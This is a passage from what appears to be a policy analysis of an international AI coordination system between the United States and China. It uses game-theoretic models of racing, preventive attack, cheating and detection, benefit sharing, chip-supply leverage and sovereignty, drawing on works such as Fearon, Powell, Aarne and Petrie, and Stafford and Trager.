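| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
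| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams cannot tell whether they are ahead or behind, because they then have no particular reason to gamble. When everything is public, a team that sees it is close behind has a strong reason to cut its precautions, and the leader has to respond. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by the enmity, so a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 20 per cent at full enmity and 40 per cent at half that enmity.

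Actual governments know a good deal about their own laboratories and less about their rival's, so the useful comparison is between the last two rows. Sharing information lowers the risk at half enmity and makes no difference at full enmity. But when skill matters more, with *μ* equal to 2, making everything public raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent at full enmity and from 19 to 23 per cent at half enmity. If the system's inspectors reported exactly how far behind the follower was, they might therefore encourage recklessness on both sides. It would be safer for them to report whether members were keeping the rules and to reveal as little as possible about how good the members' models were.

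Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view in the collection that bears her name. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when states cannot tell what their rivals can do, and recommends that they be open enough about test results and computing power to follow each other's progress. The views differ partly because Kreps is concerned with governments that start a war through misjudgement, whereas the model deals with developers who knowingly take risks to win. A shared system would face both problems, and openness that reduced one could worsen the other.

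The model is simplified in that teams choose their level of safety once, cannot react as the race unfolds, and all know how much danger they are accepting. In reality, developers disagree about what is safe, and the least worried of them may go ahead first. Lower enmity between teams would not correct an honest mistake about how safe the technology is.

### Attacking before it is too late

Another option for a state that expects to fall far behind is to attack while it still can. This is called preventive war when it leads to open fighting, but a preventive attack could also be a cyberattack or sabotage. According to Mueller, the targets might include data centres, chip factories, power lines or researchers.

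It is not obvious why a rational government would do this. War destroys things both sides value, so there should usually be a settlement both would prefer. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argues that states sometimes fail to reach one because they hide or exaggerate their strength, or because neither can be sure the other will honour the settlement later. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, builds on this second reason and shows that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war even when both sides know everything about each other.

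Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. Today the first state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. Fighting is worth 48 to it (0.6 × 80) and 32 to its rival (0.4 × 80), so both would do better to split the prize 55 to 45. But suppose the rival's progress in AI will cut the first state's chance of winning to 10 per cent within a year. Fighting will then be worth 72 to the rival, which will accept nothing less. The first state can expect 28 if it waits and 48 if it attacks now. The rival would promise to keep to the 55–45 split permanently, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger.

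*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state reaches superintelligence and finds a significant risk of a preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives, and a strike might not destroy the rival's programme. China and the United States also both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless research. The risk would rise sharply if one country's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. The United States did, after all, accept some risk of nuclear war in 1962 to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba.

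These doubts seem reasonable now, while the gap between the two countries is about seven months and neither has a decisive weapon. They are less reassuring about sabotage, which a government can deny and may think it can keep limited.

A shared system would reduce the temptation only if it prevented or at least slowed a large shift in power. A joint developer that gave both countries the same model on the same day could do this. A hotline might stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it could not prevent or slow such a shift. Better information would not be enough either. Powell notes that Britain grew more willing to fight in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted, because it had learned that no acceptable concession would satisfy him.

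Joining could itself cause a shift in power. Powell extends his argument to disputes over things that affect future bargaining strength, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in 1938. Computing power and model weights probably affect it too. A state that hands them over will be weaker in the next negotiation, and it knows this when it decides whether to join.

### When members would actually slow down

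Even a government that accepts everything so far might join the system and keep racing in secret. Whether secret racing would benefit it depends on how much of a head start it could gain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of two states values a catastrophe at 0, losing the race at 20, sharing advanced AI at 60 and winning alone at 100.

If both states race, there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. If both join and keep the rules, the chance of catastrophe falls to 5 per cent. If one state cheats without being noticed, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent, since only one side is racing, and the cheat has an 80 per cent chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs. If the other state discovers the cheating early, it starts racing too, which returns the chance of catastrophe to 20 per cent and lowers the cheat's chance of winning to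 55 per cent.

| What happens | Calculation for the first state | First state gets | Second state gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.80 × (0.50 × 100 + 0.50 × 20) | 48 | 48 |
| Both join and keep the rules | 0.95 × 60 | 57 | 57 |
| The first cheats in secret | 0.85 × (0.80 × 100 + 0.20 × 20) | 71.4 | 30.6 |
| The first cheats, and the second finds out early | 0.80 × (0.55 × 100 + 0.45 × 20) | 51.2 | 44.8 |

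When cheating stays secret, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cheating whatever the other does. If its partner complies, a state gets a payoff of 71.4 by cheating and 57 by complying. If its partner cheats, it gets 48 by cheating too and 30.6 by complying. So both cheat and get 48, although both would get 57 if they complied.

Early detection turns the game into a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Cheating now brings a state 51.2, less than the 57 from keeping the rules, so neither state has a reason to cheat if it trusts the other to keep them.

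Trust still matters, because a state that expects the other to race should race too. With these numbers, complying is the better choice if a state thinks there is at least a 36 per cent chance that its partner will comply. This threshold is low largely because misplaced trust now does much less harm. If a state complies while its partner cheats, it ends up 17.4 points worse off than if it had raced when it doesn't notice the cheating, but only 3.2 points worse off when it notices early. Jervis considers the fear of being exploited the main force behind the security dilemma, and he values inspection because it eases that fear. He also suggests dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side risks much before it has seen the other deliver.

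Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach a similar conclusion. They study AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that could prove what the chip had computed or block forbidden computations. In their model, an agreement is stable if

*W* × (1 − *R*) × *P* < 1

where *W* is the value of winning compared with continued cooperation, *R* is the risk of catastrophe in a race, and *P* is the chance that the first state to cheat will win. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation and a race carries a 10 per cent risk, cheating does not pay unless the cheat has at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, the figure falls to 56 per cent, and even a small head start could be enough. The result therefore depends heavily on how much a government wants to dominate. Aarne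 and Petrie also treat losing as no better than a catastrophe, which they admit is unrealistic and makes racing look less tempting than it may be.

The most stable agreement in this model is the one that gives a cheat the smallest head start. Aarne and Petrie therefore prefer chips that only report their activity over chips that enforce the rules themselves, although enforcement sounds safer. If one state secretly finds a way around the enforcement, its rival's chips remain locked, and the cheat pulls further ahead while the rival works out how to unlock them. With chips that only report, the rival can start racing as soon as it detects a violation. But an agreement based on reporting can collapse very quickly, since both sides still own large amounts of unrestricted computing power.

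A more dangerous race can push states to negotiate, but it can also give them a reason to bully each other. If the chance of catastrophe when both race rises from 20 to 60 per cent and the figures for secret cheating stay the same, each state gets only 24 from a full race, less than the 30.6 it would get as the victim of cheating. Game theorists call this situation Chicken. A state that can convince its rival that it will race regardless may force the rival to hold back. Jervis gives a milder example from Europe, where Charles de Gaulle won concessions by threatening to break up the Common Market, which the other members valued too much to lose.

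### The case for winning instead

Some Americans accept that a race is dangerous and conclude that the United States should win it by a wide margin. Like Dario Amodei, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a lead would allow more caution. He argued in 2024 that with such a lead, the country could oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support, because in it a larger lead allows the leader to be more careful when capabilities are public. So an agreement that helped the follower catch up, without making the two sides less hostile, could increase the danger.

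But Rendall and colleagues object that the plan works only if China stands by while the United States gains a decisive advantage, and Washington then uses its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator at home.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit in California, compares such a national project with three other paths. They rate the national project's risks of war, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule as high, and its risk of misuse by terrorists and other outsiders as low. They rate an internationally coordinated halt as low on every risk except authoritarian rule, which they rate as medium, but they concede that a halt would be difficult to carry out. The ratings are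 judgements and reflect the institute's belief that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity if anyone built it soon. A reader who thinks AI is easier to control would find the national project less alarming, though the risk of war would remain.

The leader can also make the race somewhat safer without joining a shared system. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing methods for keeping AI under control, because no state gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing control methods would help a rival that wanted to be careful, but it would not give more time to a frightened rival.

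The leader's choice depends above all on how likely it thinks it is to win. In the example above, an equal share of a joint system is worth 57. A state with a 70 per cent chance of winning can expect 60.8 from racing, so it would refuse to join on equal terms, while its rival can expect only 35.2 and would accept. The break-even point is a chance of about 64 per cent. Nobody knows how likely a seven-month lead makes winning, but many people in Washington seem to think the chance is above 64 per cent.

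Both states could still gain from an unequal bargain. If the leader's share were worth 65 and the follower's 55, the leader could expect 61.75 and the follower 52.25 after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, which is more than either could expect from racing. Aarne and Petrie likewise suggest that the state that is behind could win over a reluctant leader with concessions. China would then have to accept the smaller share of a system meant to make it feel secure.

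## Incentives: what each state would gain by joining

Whether the United States, China or any other state joins a central AI coordination system depends on the terms. A system can attract members with inducements such as access to AI, income, shared costs or promises of protection, which make membership better than their present position. It can also make staying out worse by threatening penalties such as lost trade or a ban on buying chips.

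Inducements and penalties can both get a government to join, but a state that joins only to avoid a penalty can end up worse off than if the system had never existed. Suppose a state's situation today is worth 50 to it, and the system's rules would reduce that by 5. With an inducement worth 10, membership is worth 55. With no inducement and a penalty that cuts the value of staying out to 40, the state still joins, but it ends up at 45. It then has a strong reason to look for a way around the penalty, perhaps by building its own chip industry, and to leave once it finds one.

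### What a system can offer and withhold

Benefit sharing means giving other states access to AI, computing power, income or know-how, often in return for restraint. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources that go into AI (chips, data, trained people, methods), access to finished models, and the money that AI earns. Because suppliers can withdraw access, they tend to prefer sharing it, while recipients would rather have the resources.

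States might also join for security and influence. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States might use AI benefits in diplomacy, lists protection in war, better defences against biological weapons, promises not to build certain offensive systems, and a say in how developers test and release new models. The essay also distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. Medicines or aid would barely change the balance of power, but unmonitored access to the best models could. A state that gives up its own advanced AI programme may insist on a share of power, because benefits alone would leave it dependent on the other side's goodwill.

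*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) combines inducements and penalties. Its name recalls "Atoms for Peace", Eisenhower's 1953 speech offering to spread peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Members would commit to regulate frontier AI at home, to share its benefits, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and to work together to keep dangerous AI out of the hands of non-members. The shared benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier chips and software.

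Penalties also hurt the states that impose them. When Washington was rewriting its chip export rules in 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that overly tight controls would cut American companies off from major foreign markets and probably slow AI development, while dropping the controls on every country except China would let large-scale smuggling continue. It recommended sorting countries into tiers and trading chips for concessions from states that lean towards neither great power. A ban that hurts American exporters is harder to keep up for years, and a government deciding whether to join will take that into account.

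### The leader

The United States already leads in AI, so access to a shared system would give it little. Forethought still lists several reasons for the country to join Intelsat for AGI, a proposed project with its allies in which it would hold the majority.

One reason for the United States to join is to share the cost of training. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. The other eight founders would together own 15 per cent and invest in proportion, so they would cover about $150 billion of such a run. But Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028. The eight would then cover about $1 billion, and even a run costing ten times as much would save the United States only about $10 billion. Cost sharing would be a serious incentive only if training became too expensive for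 the richest companies in the world.

Forethought also expects a joint project to attract talent. Foreign researchers might hesitate to help build AGI that would leave the United States wholly dominant, and some of the best Americans might not want to work for a government project with strict security rules. This is plausible, but the researchers of Chinese origin Qian followed have shown little reluctance so far, and a project founded without China would do little to reassure them.

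A secure supply of chips is worth more, because money alone can't guarantee it when everyone wants the same chips. The partners could give the project priority, persuade manufacturers to expand, and agree not to supply countries that break the rules. However, O'Keefe notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and Taiwan would not be a founding member. The most important promise to supply chips would therefore have to come from outside the group.

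The last attraction listed is that partners would limit the concentration of power. American citizens may well value this, but a president who would otherwise hold that power might see it as a drawback.

Forethought describes more dramatic penalties. Allies could refuse to supply chips or chipmaking machines, threaten to sell them to China, close their markets to American AI, or forbid their citizens to work on it. They could start a rival project, as European countries did with Airbus. Some countries might threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Carrying out most of these threats would hurt the country that made them, and many of these countries rely on American protection. Forethought accepts that such threats are very unlikely today, but argues that governments would behave differently if they thought AGI was close and feared losing all influence. It adds that mild threats might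 be enough because the plan asks little of the United States. However, asking less of the United States also makes the plan less reassuring to other countries.

American incentives also depend on what the country's leaders expect from AI. If they think it will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, cost sharing is a stronger reason to join. If they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, they would give up much more for a project that made them safer, and their allies' threats would become more believable. Forethought thinks the project is more likely if leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but that they are more likely to expect something like electricity or the internet.

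Nearly all of these incentives are for joining with allies. China can offer the United States little of the chips or money that American companies need, but it can offer restraint. *Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes that Washington give a rival narrow AI tools suited to defence in return for a credible promise to stop the rival's most dangerous AI development and not steal American model weights. The United States would then have a more secure lead and more time for safety work. That is a large gain if the promise holds, but an American government that thinks it can keep its lead anyway will still doubt that it needs to make this exchange.

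### The follower

China is already under many of the penalties that a system could threaten, including the controls on chips and chipmaking machines. Threatening to impose them would therefore have little effect, but offering to lift them could be a powerful incentive. The offer would become less valuable as China's own chip industry improved. O'Keefe acknowledges this weakness in *Chips for Peace*.

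Chinese companies already get a lot from renting and distillation, but they lack access that is legal, plentiful and dependable. A subscription to an American model that Washington could cancel during a dispute over Taiwan would address none of Beijing's larger concerns.

Dependable access creates the opposite problem for the United States. O'Keefe warns that a recipient might leave the agreement and take the shared chips and weights with it. *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes China's fear that it could halt its most advanced work, only for the United States to break its promises and keep sole control of a powerful technology. Making the benefits harder to withdraw gives China more reason to trust the deal but the United States less.

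### Paying the follower in technology

*The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, partly addresses this problem. In it, Stafford and Trager model a bargain like the one behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states that gave up nuclear weapons received civilian nuclear technology. The paper is a preliminary draft, so its general logic deserves more weight than its exact results.

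The model has two states, a leader and a follower, and runs in rounds. In each round, each state decides whether to fund research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. An ordinary discovery benefits a state in every later round, and twice as much if its rival doesn't have it. Any discovery may turn out to be "transformative AI", the breakthrough that ends the race. From then on, the winner receives an extra benefit every round and the loser suffers a loss. Neither state knows beforehand how many discoveries it will take to reach transformative AI.

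The bargain works as follows:

1. The follower stops its research in the dangerous field. In practice, it might continue in related fields, as long as they did not bring it too close to the breakthrough.
2. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one. The follower's knowledge grows, but the gap between them stays the same.
3. If the leader fails to share, or the follower resumes research, the deal ends and both go back to pursuing their own interests, which usually means racing.
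4. The leader keeps the final discovery, transformative AI, to itself.

By joining, the leader becomes certain to finish first, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting. The follower receives a steady supply of technology that the leader has already tested, without paying for the research. Because the follower never falls further behind, its threat to start racing again remains as strong as on the day it signed, which deters the leader from breaking the agreement.

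Paying the follower in cash can destroy its threat to race. Suppose a follower more than ten discoveries behind has no hope of catching up and would not race even if the payments stopped. Under a cash deal, the leader continues its research, the follower does none, and the gap widens. Once the gap passes ten, the leader can stop paying. The follower can foresee this, so it will break the deal while it still has a chance, say at nine. The leader can foresee that too, so at eight it has no reason to pay a rival that is about to break the deal. The same reasoning applies at seven, six and every smaller gap, so the two never reach a deal. A single large payment at the start does no better, because the follower can take the money and race anyway.

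If discoveries are rare, cash payments may last long enough to satisfy the follower, and in some versions of the model cash works where technology does not. Technology does better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the decisive one is probably far off. Ordinary discoveries in AI are coming quickly today, but whether the decisive one is probably far off is one of the most disputed questions in the field.

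A large gap between the leader and the follower makes agreement easier when ordinary discoveries are worth little. A distant follower has no chance of winning, so it will accept a deal or drop out without one.

When ordinary discoveries are worth more, a follower will do research for the everyday benefits, however far behind it is. It would still prefer to receive the technology free, but a leader that is far ahead has little to fear from the follower and does not want to share discoveries it could exploit alone. When the gap is small, the leader is worried enough to share, but the follower thinks it can win. If the prize is large enough, there may be a range of gaps in between where both prefer the bargain. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

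In one worked example, a state that does research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in each round, and one discovery in ten is transformative. A leader working alone would therefore need 25 rounds on average to make a transformative discovery. The bargain works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the follower prefers to race, and if it is three or more, the leader does. When the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1, the bargain fails at every gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share. Higher stakes can therefore make an agreement easier. But if ordinary AI becomes valuable enough, the bargain also fails at every gap, and both states race.

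Nobody can say whether a seven-month gap is too small, too large or about right, because months can't be converted into the discoveries used in the model. The growing value of everyday AI counts against the bargain. Copying does too, because the leader has less to offer when the follower can take much of the technology without permission.

The model's most serious omission is violence. The follower agrees to let the leader reach transformative AI first and to live with the consequences of losing from then on. In the model it can respond only by racing, but a nuclear power that saw permanent defeat approaching could also turn to sabotage or war. For China to accept this role in a shared system, losing would have to be made much less frightening, for example by promising China a share in the final breakthrough. The leader would then give up part of what made the deal attractive to it.

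Dennis and colleagues also warn that sharing too much technology too early might narrow the gap and tempt a follower into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Stafford and Trager's bargain avoids this by having the leader release older discoveries at the same rate as it makes new ones. That rule would be hard to apply, since the two governments would first have to agree on what counts as one discovery. Stafford and Trager suggest handing over everything discovered up to a certain date, which would be simpler.

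### States that supply the chips

The United States leads in frontier AI, but its chip supply depends on the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By O'Keefe's 2024 count, the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contributed more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. The chain includes ASML in the Netherlands, South Korea's Samsung, which is one of TSMC's few competitors, and Japanese suppliers of equipment and materials.

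These states can expect something in return for joining. Forethought suggests that the project promise very large orders, so that chip companies lose nothing by turning other customers away. Its plan would also give the supplier countries founding stakes, though an equal split among the eight smaller founders would leave each with less than 2 per cent. *Sharing the AI Windfall* also proposes money and stronger American protection, using Taiwan as its example. For a small country near China, protection could be worth more than any share of the profits.

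A say in export controls may be the most useful incentive. The supplier states already coordinate with Washington to restrict sales to China. O'Keefe expects that as this cooperation becomes more important, these states will want formal procedures to keep the stronger members from acting on impulse. The model would be COCOM, the Cold War committee through which Western countries coordinated their export controls. A Dutch government that gives up sales to China under American pressure would at least be able to argue about the next restriction as a member.

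States that advanced chip production depends on are harder to threaten. A system that needs ASML's machines can't easily cut the Netherlands off from AI chips, because the Dutch could withhold the machines in response. But no supplier can make an advanced chip alone, so a country that used this leverage would also harm its own industry. The likely result is a bargain that gives each supplier generous terms but not control of the system.

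If the system included China, these states would no longer need compensation for lost Chinese customers and might regain some of them. But they matter to Washington partly because of its rivalry with China, and they could lose influence if the two powers began to settle chip policy between themselves.

### States with little AI

Most countries have no prospect of building frontier AI, so they would give up almost nothing by promising not to build it. They could gain a great deal from using it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that AI's current development could exclude billions of people from its benefits, and that no systematic mechanism exists to prevent this.

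Dennis and colleagues consider whether the market might provide access to AI anyway. People in most countries can already use the leading chatbots or download capable models, and prices have fallen quickly, but price still matters. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading Anthropic model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month, equal to 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. About a third of the world's people also lacked reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37 per cent were online in 2023. Cables and electricity would give many governments a stronger reason to join than a more capable model would.

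Money is the most flexible offer. Forethought would divide the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing half equally and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified and the project paid out $1 trillion a year in profits, a country of 80 million people would receive around $760 million, or less than $10 a person. A country of one million would get about $270 million, or $270 a person. The scheme would be very attractive to small states but hardly noticeable to large ones, unless profits were far greater.

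Recipients would also have good reason to doubt the promise. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN target of spending 0.7 per cent of national income on foreign aid. They discuss a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits, but companies have little incentive to adopt it. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to a non-profit, then planned to drop the cap to attract investors.

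The leading states would expect something in return, usually diplomatic support, help against chip smuggling or a preference for their companies' products. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) observe in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. China has made "shared benefits" a principle of its Global AI Governance Initiative, and in 2024 the United States pledged $100 million through its own partnership. O'Keefe expects Chinese aid to come with fewer conditions, so a system with strict rules would have to be more generous to compete. States with little AI of their own benefit from this competition, and a single system uniting the two donors might leave them with worse offers.

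Donated AI services can also keep a recipient dependent. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, recommended giving other countries useful AI applications partly so that they would want less frontier computing power of their own. It favoured partnering with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which can afford large data centres, but with safeguards to keep them from overtaking America in computing power. Dennis and colleagues see dependence as a danger for poorer states. A country that has built its hospitals and tax offices around a donated service is more vulnerable to pressure than one that never had it, because the donor can threaten to take it away.

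O'Keefe proposes letting the likely recipients lead in deciding what they should receive. This would make the offer more useful and legitimate, but it would do little to protect them if a later government in Washington or Beijing wanted to use the service as leverage. For that protection, they would need a benefit they could keep, such as training for their own engineers.

### Gaining a lot or gaining more than the rival

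Every inducement so far rests on the assumption that a state will join if it ends up better off. Many realist scholars of international relations, who treat the struggle for security and power as basic, reject this assumption. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) argues that optimists about international institutions misunderstand how much the absence of a world government inhibits cooperation. With nobody to protect them, states worry about relative gains, or how much they gain compared with a rival. In a passage that the political scientist Lieshout quotes, Grieco writes that a state will refuse to join or will leave an arrangement if it believes its partners are gaining more, even when its own gains are large.

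In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) accepts that concern about relative gains can block cooperation between two states, but finds that it matters much less when there are more than two. For example, if a state gains 8 from a deal and its partner gains 10, it falls 2 behind its partner but gains 8 on every state outside the deal. A state with several rivals may think this worthwhile. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objects that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. He views Powell's model of when relative gains matter more favorably, though he thinks it leaves out other reasons for states to care about them.

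The United States and China are so far ahead of everyone else in AI that each has only one serious rival. Snidal agrees with Grieco that in this case concern about who gains more can hinder cooperation, so his result is less reassuring for AI than it might seem. The Netherlands or Kenya can join without worrying much about who gains more.

The engineer Eric Drexler makes a more hopeful argument in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), which considers what would happen if AI made everyone's resources grow enormously. Suppose two states each have half of the world's wealth. If the total grows by 50 per cent and one state takes 90 per cent of it, the other is left with less than a third of what it had. If the total grows a thousandfold and one state takes 90 per cent, the other still ends up 200 times as rich as before. Drexler concludes that when the possible gains are this large, a reasonable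 share is worth nearly as much as everything, and trying to take everything risks a fight that could ruin both states.

The argument depends on how much a state values each further gain. Drexler uses logarithmic utility, so every doubling of wealth is worth the same amount. Going from 1 to 2 is as good as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

To see what follows, give each state 1 unit of wealth today. If AI multiplies the total by 1,000, there will be 2,000 units, and an equal split gives each state 1,000. Alternatively, a state can gamble on taking everything. If it wins, it gets 1,999 units while the loser keeps its original 1, and if it loses, it keeps its own 1. Since the logarithm of 1 is zero, the gamble beats the equal split only if

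*p* × ln 1,999 > ln 1,000

where *p* is the chance of winning. This requires *p* to exceed 91 per cent. If wealth merely doubles, an equal split gives each state 2 units and a winner gets 3, so the gamble pays above 63 per cent.

For a state that cares only about its share of total wealth, the break-even chance of winning is 50 per cent, however large the growth. After a thousandfold expansion, the winner has 99.95 per cent of the wealth and the loser 0.05 per cent. After a doubling, they have 75 and 25 per cent. In both cases, a gamble at even odds gives an average share of 50 per cent, the same as the equal split.

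The same calculation shows how unequal a deal could be. The last column gives the shares of the total that a leader with a 70 per cent chance of winning could take while leaving both states better off than if they gambled.

| Growth in total wealth | Chance of winning needed if a state values its own wealth | Chance needed if it values only its share | Leader's share in a deal that both prefer, if they value their own wealth |
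|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 63% | 50% | 54% to 65% |
| 10 times | 78% | 50% | 39% to 88% |
| 1,000 times | 91% | 50% | 10% to 99.5% |

If both states care only about their share of total wealth, no deal can leave both better off, because one state's gain is the other's loss. If they care instead about how much wealth they have, and expect total wealth to grow a thousandfold, they would fail to reach a deal only if they negotiated very badly.

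Real governments probably fall somewhere in between. If a state counts its rival's gains against its own at half weight, the chance of winning it needs after a thousandfold expansion drops from 91 to 64 per cent. Fear of war raises the chance a state needs. If gambling carried a 5 per cent risk of a war that left each side with a tenth of what it has today, a state that cared only about its own wealth would need a 97 per cent chance of winning whenever war was avoided. If the risk of war were 10 per cent, no chance of winning would be high enough to justify gambling.

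Drexler's argument also requires leaders to foresee the whole expansion and make a single decision about it, as he acknowledges in a later essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. A thousandfold expansion is about ten doublings. Leaders who looked only one doubling ahead would face the 63 per cent threshold each time and might never notice the larger gain. No government has planned for growth on this scale, and it is hard to imagine one giving up a military advantage today because of a forecast that everyone will soon be rich.

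Grieco's case is strongest on security, because wealth can also buy weapons. In the later essay, Drexler grants that the desire for power over others remains a problem, but thinks good defences could keep a poorer state safe beside a much richer one. He leaves the proof for elsewhere. Until someone proves this, China has a sound reason to compare its gains with those of the United States, since a system that made China 200 times richer and the United States 1,800 times richer could still leave China unable to defend itself.

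## Sovereignty: which powers a member gives up and who receives them

Sovereignty broadly means a state's right and ability to decide its own affairs without outside authority. A state that joins a central AI coordination system lets other states take part in decisions it used to make alone, which critics at home would call a loss of sovereignty. But sovereignty has several parts, and a state can give up some of one to gain more of another.

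### Four meanings of sovereignty

*Rethinking the sovereign state model* (Krasner, 2001) distinguishes four meanings of sovereignty. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states, which lets a state sign treaties as an equal. Westphalian sovereignty is the absence of any outside authority inside the state. Domestic sovereignty is a government's authority over its own people and its ability to enforce its rules. Interdependence sovereignty is control over what crosses the borders, such as goods, money and ideas. Krasner now prefers "Vattelian" to "Westphalian", because the Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel developed the idea more than a century after the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, which had almost nothing to do with it.

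A state can have some of these without the others. During the Cold War, the states of eastern Europe had full recognition while the Soviet Union interfered heavily in their governments. Taiwan governs itself, but most states do not recognise it. An AI project would have to deal with such cases. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, Taiwan would buy its stake as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization.

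When a state joins a coordination system, it uses its legal sovereignty to give up some Westphalian sovereignty. European Union members did this when they signed treaties creating a court with authority over them.

In return, a state might gain control over what crosses its borders. AI makes that control harder to keep, because engineers can carry training data abroad in a suitcase and customs officers cannot stop the download of an open-weight model. If the United States and China both tracked their large data centres and reported dangerous training runs, each would have some protection against threats from the other's territory. Neither can get that protection alone. To get it, each would have to accept foreign inspectors or monitoring devices at home.

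Joining could also increase a state's domestic sovereignty. A government that promises to keep its companies within agreed limits needs the power to license and inspect them, and a treaty gives it a reason to take that power. Companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek might then lose more freedom than the state that signed.

Governments have traded autonomy for other benefits before. After Greece lost a war with Turkey in 1897 and its finances collapsed, it let a commission of the great powers control the revenue from its salt, tobacco and main port. In the Ottoman Empire, a debt administration run by foreign bondholders had more than eight thousand employees by 1912. Krasner explains that having some control over a borrower's money made lenders willing to lend, or to charge less. Inspectors could similarly make a state's promises under an AI treaty more believable. But Greece was bankrupt when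 it agreed, and neither the United States nor China is nearly that desperate.

### Pooling and delegation

A state can pool authority with the other members or delegate it to a separate body, a distinction Hooghe and Marks (2014) draw in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*. When states pool authority, they decide jointly, usually by vote, and each risks being outvoted on something it cares about. When they delegate, they give an independent body conditional authority to act, and that body may pursue its own agenda.

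Many organisations pool power among their members without delegating much to staff, or delegate without pooling. The International Maritime Organization, which sets safety rules for shipping, decides by simple majority, but its staff of about 300 mostly provide secretarial help. In the Andean Community, a group of South American states, the secretariat drafts laws and can take members to court, but the members have kept their vetoes over final decisions. Hooghe and Marks scored 72 organisations as they stood in 2010 and found practically no correlation between pooling and delegation.

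The distinction between delegating decisions and accepting majority votes matters a great deal in a system with only two members. If the United States and China each had one vote, a majority would require both, so any disagreement would end in deadlock. To break it, they would have to bring in other states or delegate the decision, perhaps to a director, a panel of experts or an AI system, though an AI system might be misaligned. In a joint laboratory of equals, the two governments would therefore have to decide whether to delegate long before either risked being outvoted.

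Hooghe and Marks also found that organisations with many members tend to delegate and pool more authority. Organisations that deal with many policy areas delegate more but pool less, probably because governments fear losing a vote on an issue that matters to their own citizens. AI affects jobs, schools, policing and war, so an AI coordination system might fit this second group even if it looks specialised on paper. If the pattern holds, members would let a secretariat do much of the work but keep their vetoes. However, the pattern comes from bodies that mostly deal with less dangerous subjects, and a severe AI accident might change governments' views quickly.

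Informal groups can also make joint decisions without giving any body authority to act. Abbott and Biersteker (2024) call this "soft pooling". The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September is closer to this than to either formal type. If officials using the channel agreed on a common threshold for reporting, that would be a joint decision, but either government could still ignore it.

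### The powers at stake

The main powers a member might give up are the powers to train frontier models, keep secrets, use AI in war, control chips on its soil, set its own AI rules, and block decisions it dislikes. The table compares the incident channel, an inspectorate that enforces minimum standards, and a joint developer with a monopoly, such as Forethought's Intelsat for AGI.

| Power | Warning channel | Inspectorate | Joint developer with a monopoly |
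|---|---|---|---|
| Train frontier models | Kept | Kept, within agreed safety rules | Lost above the treaty's threshold, unless the project approves |
| Keep secrets | Kept, except for reported incidents | Partly lost to inspectors | Mostly lost to partners inside the project |
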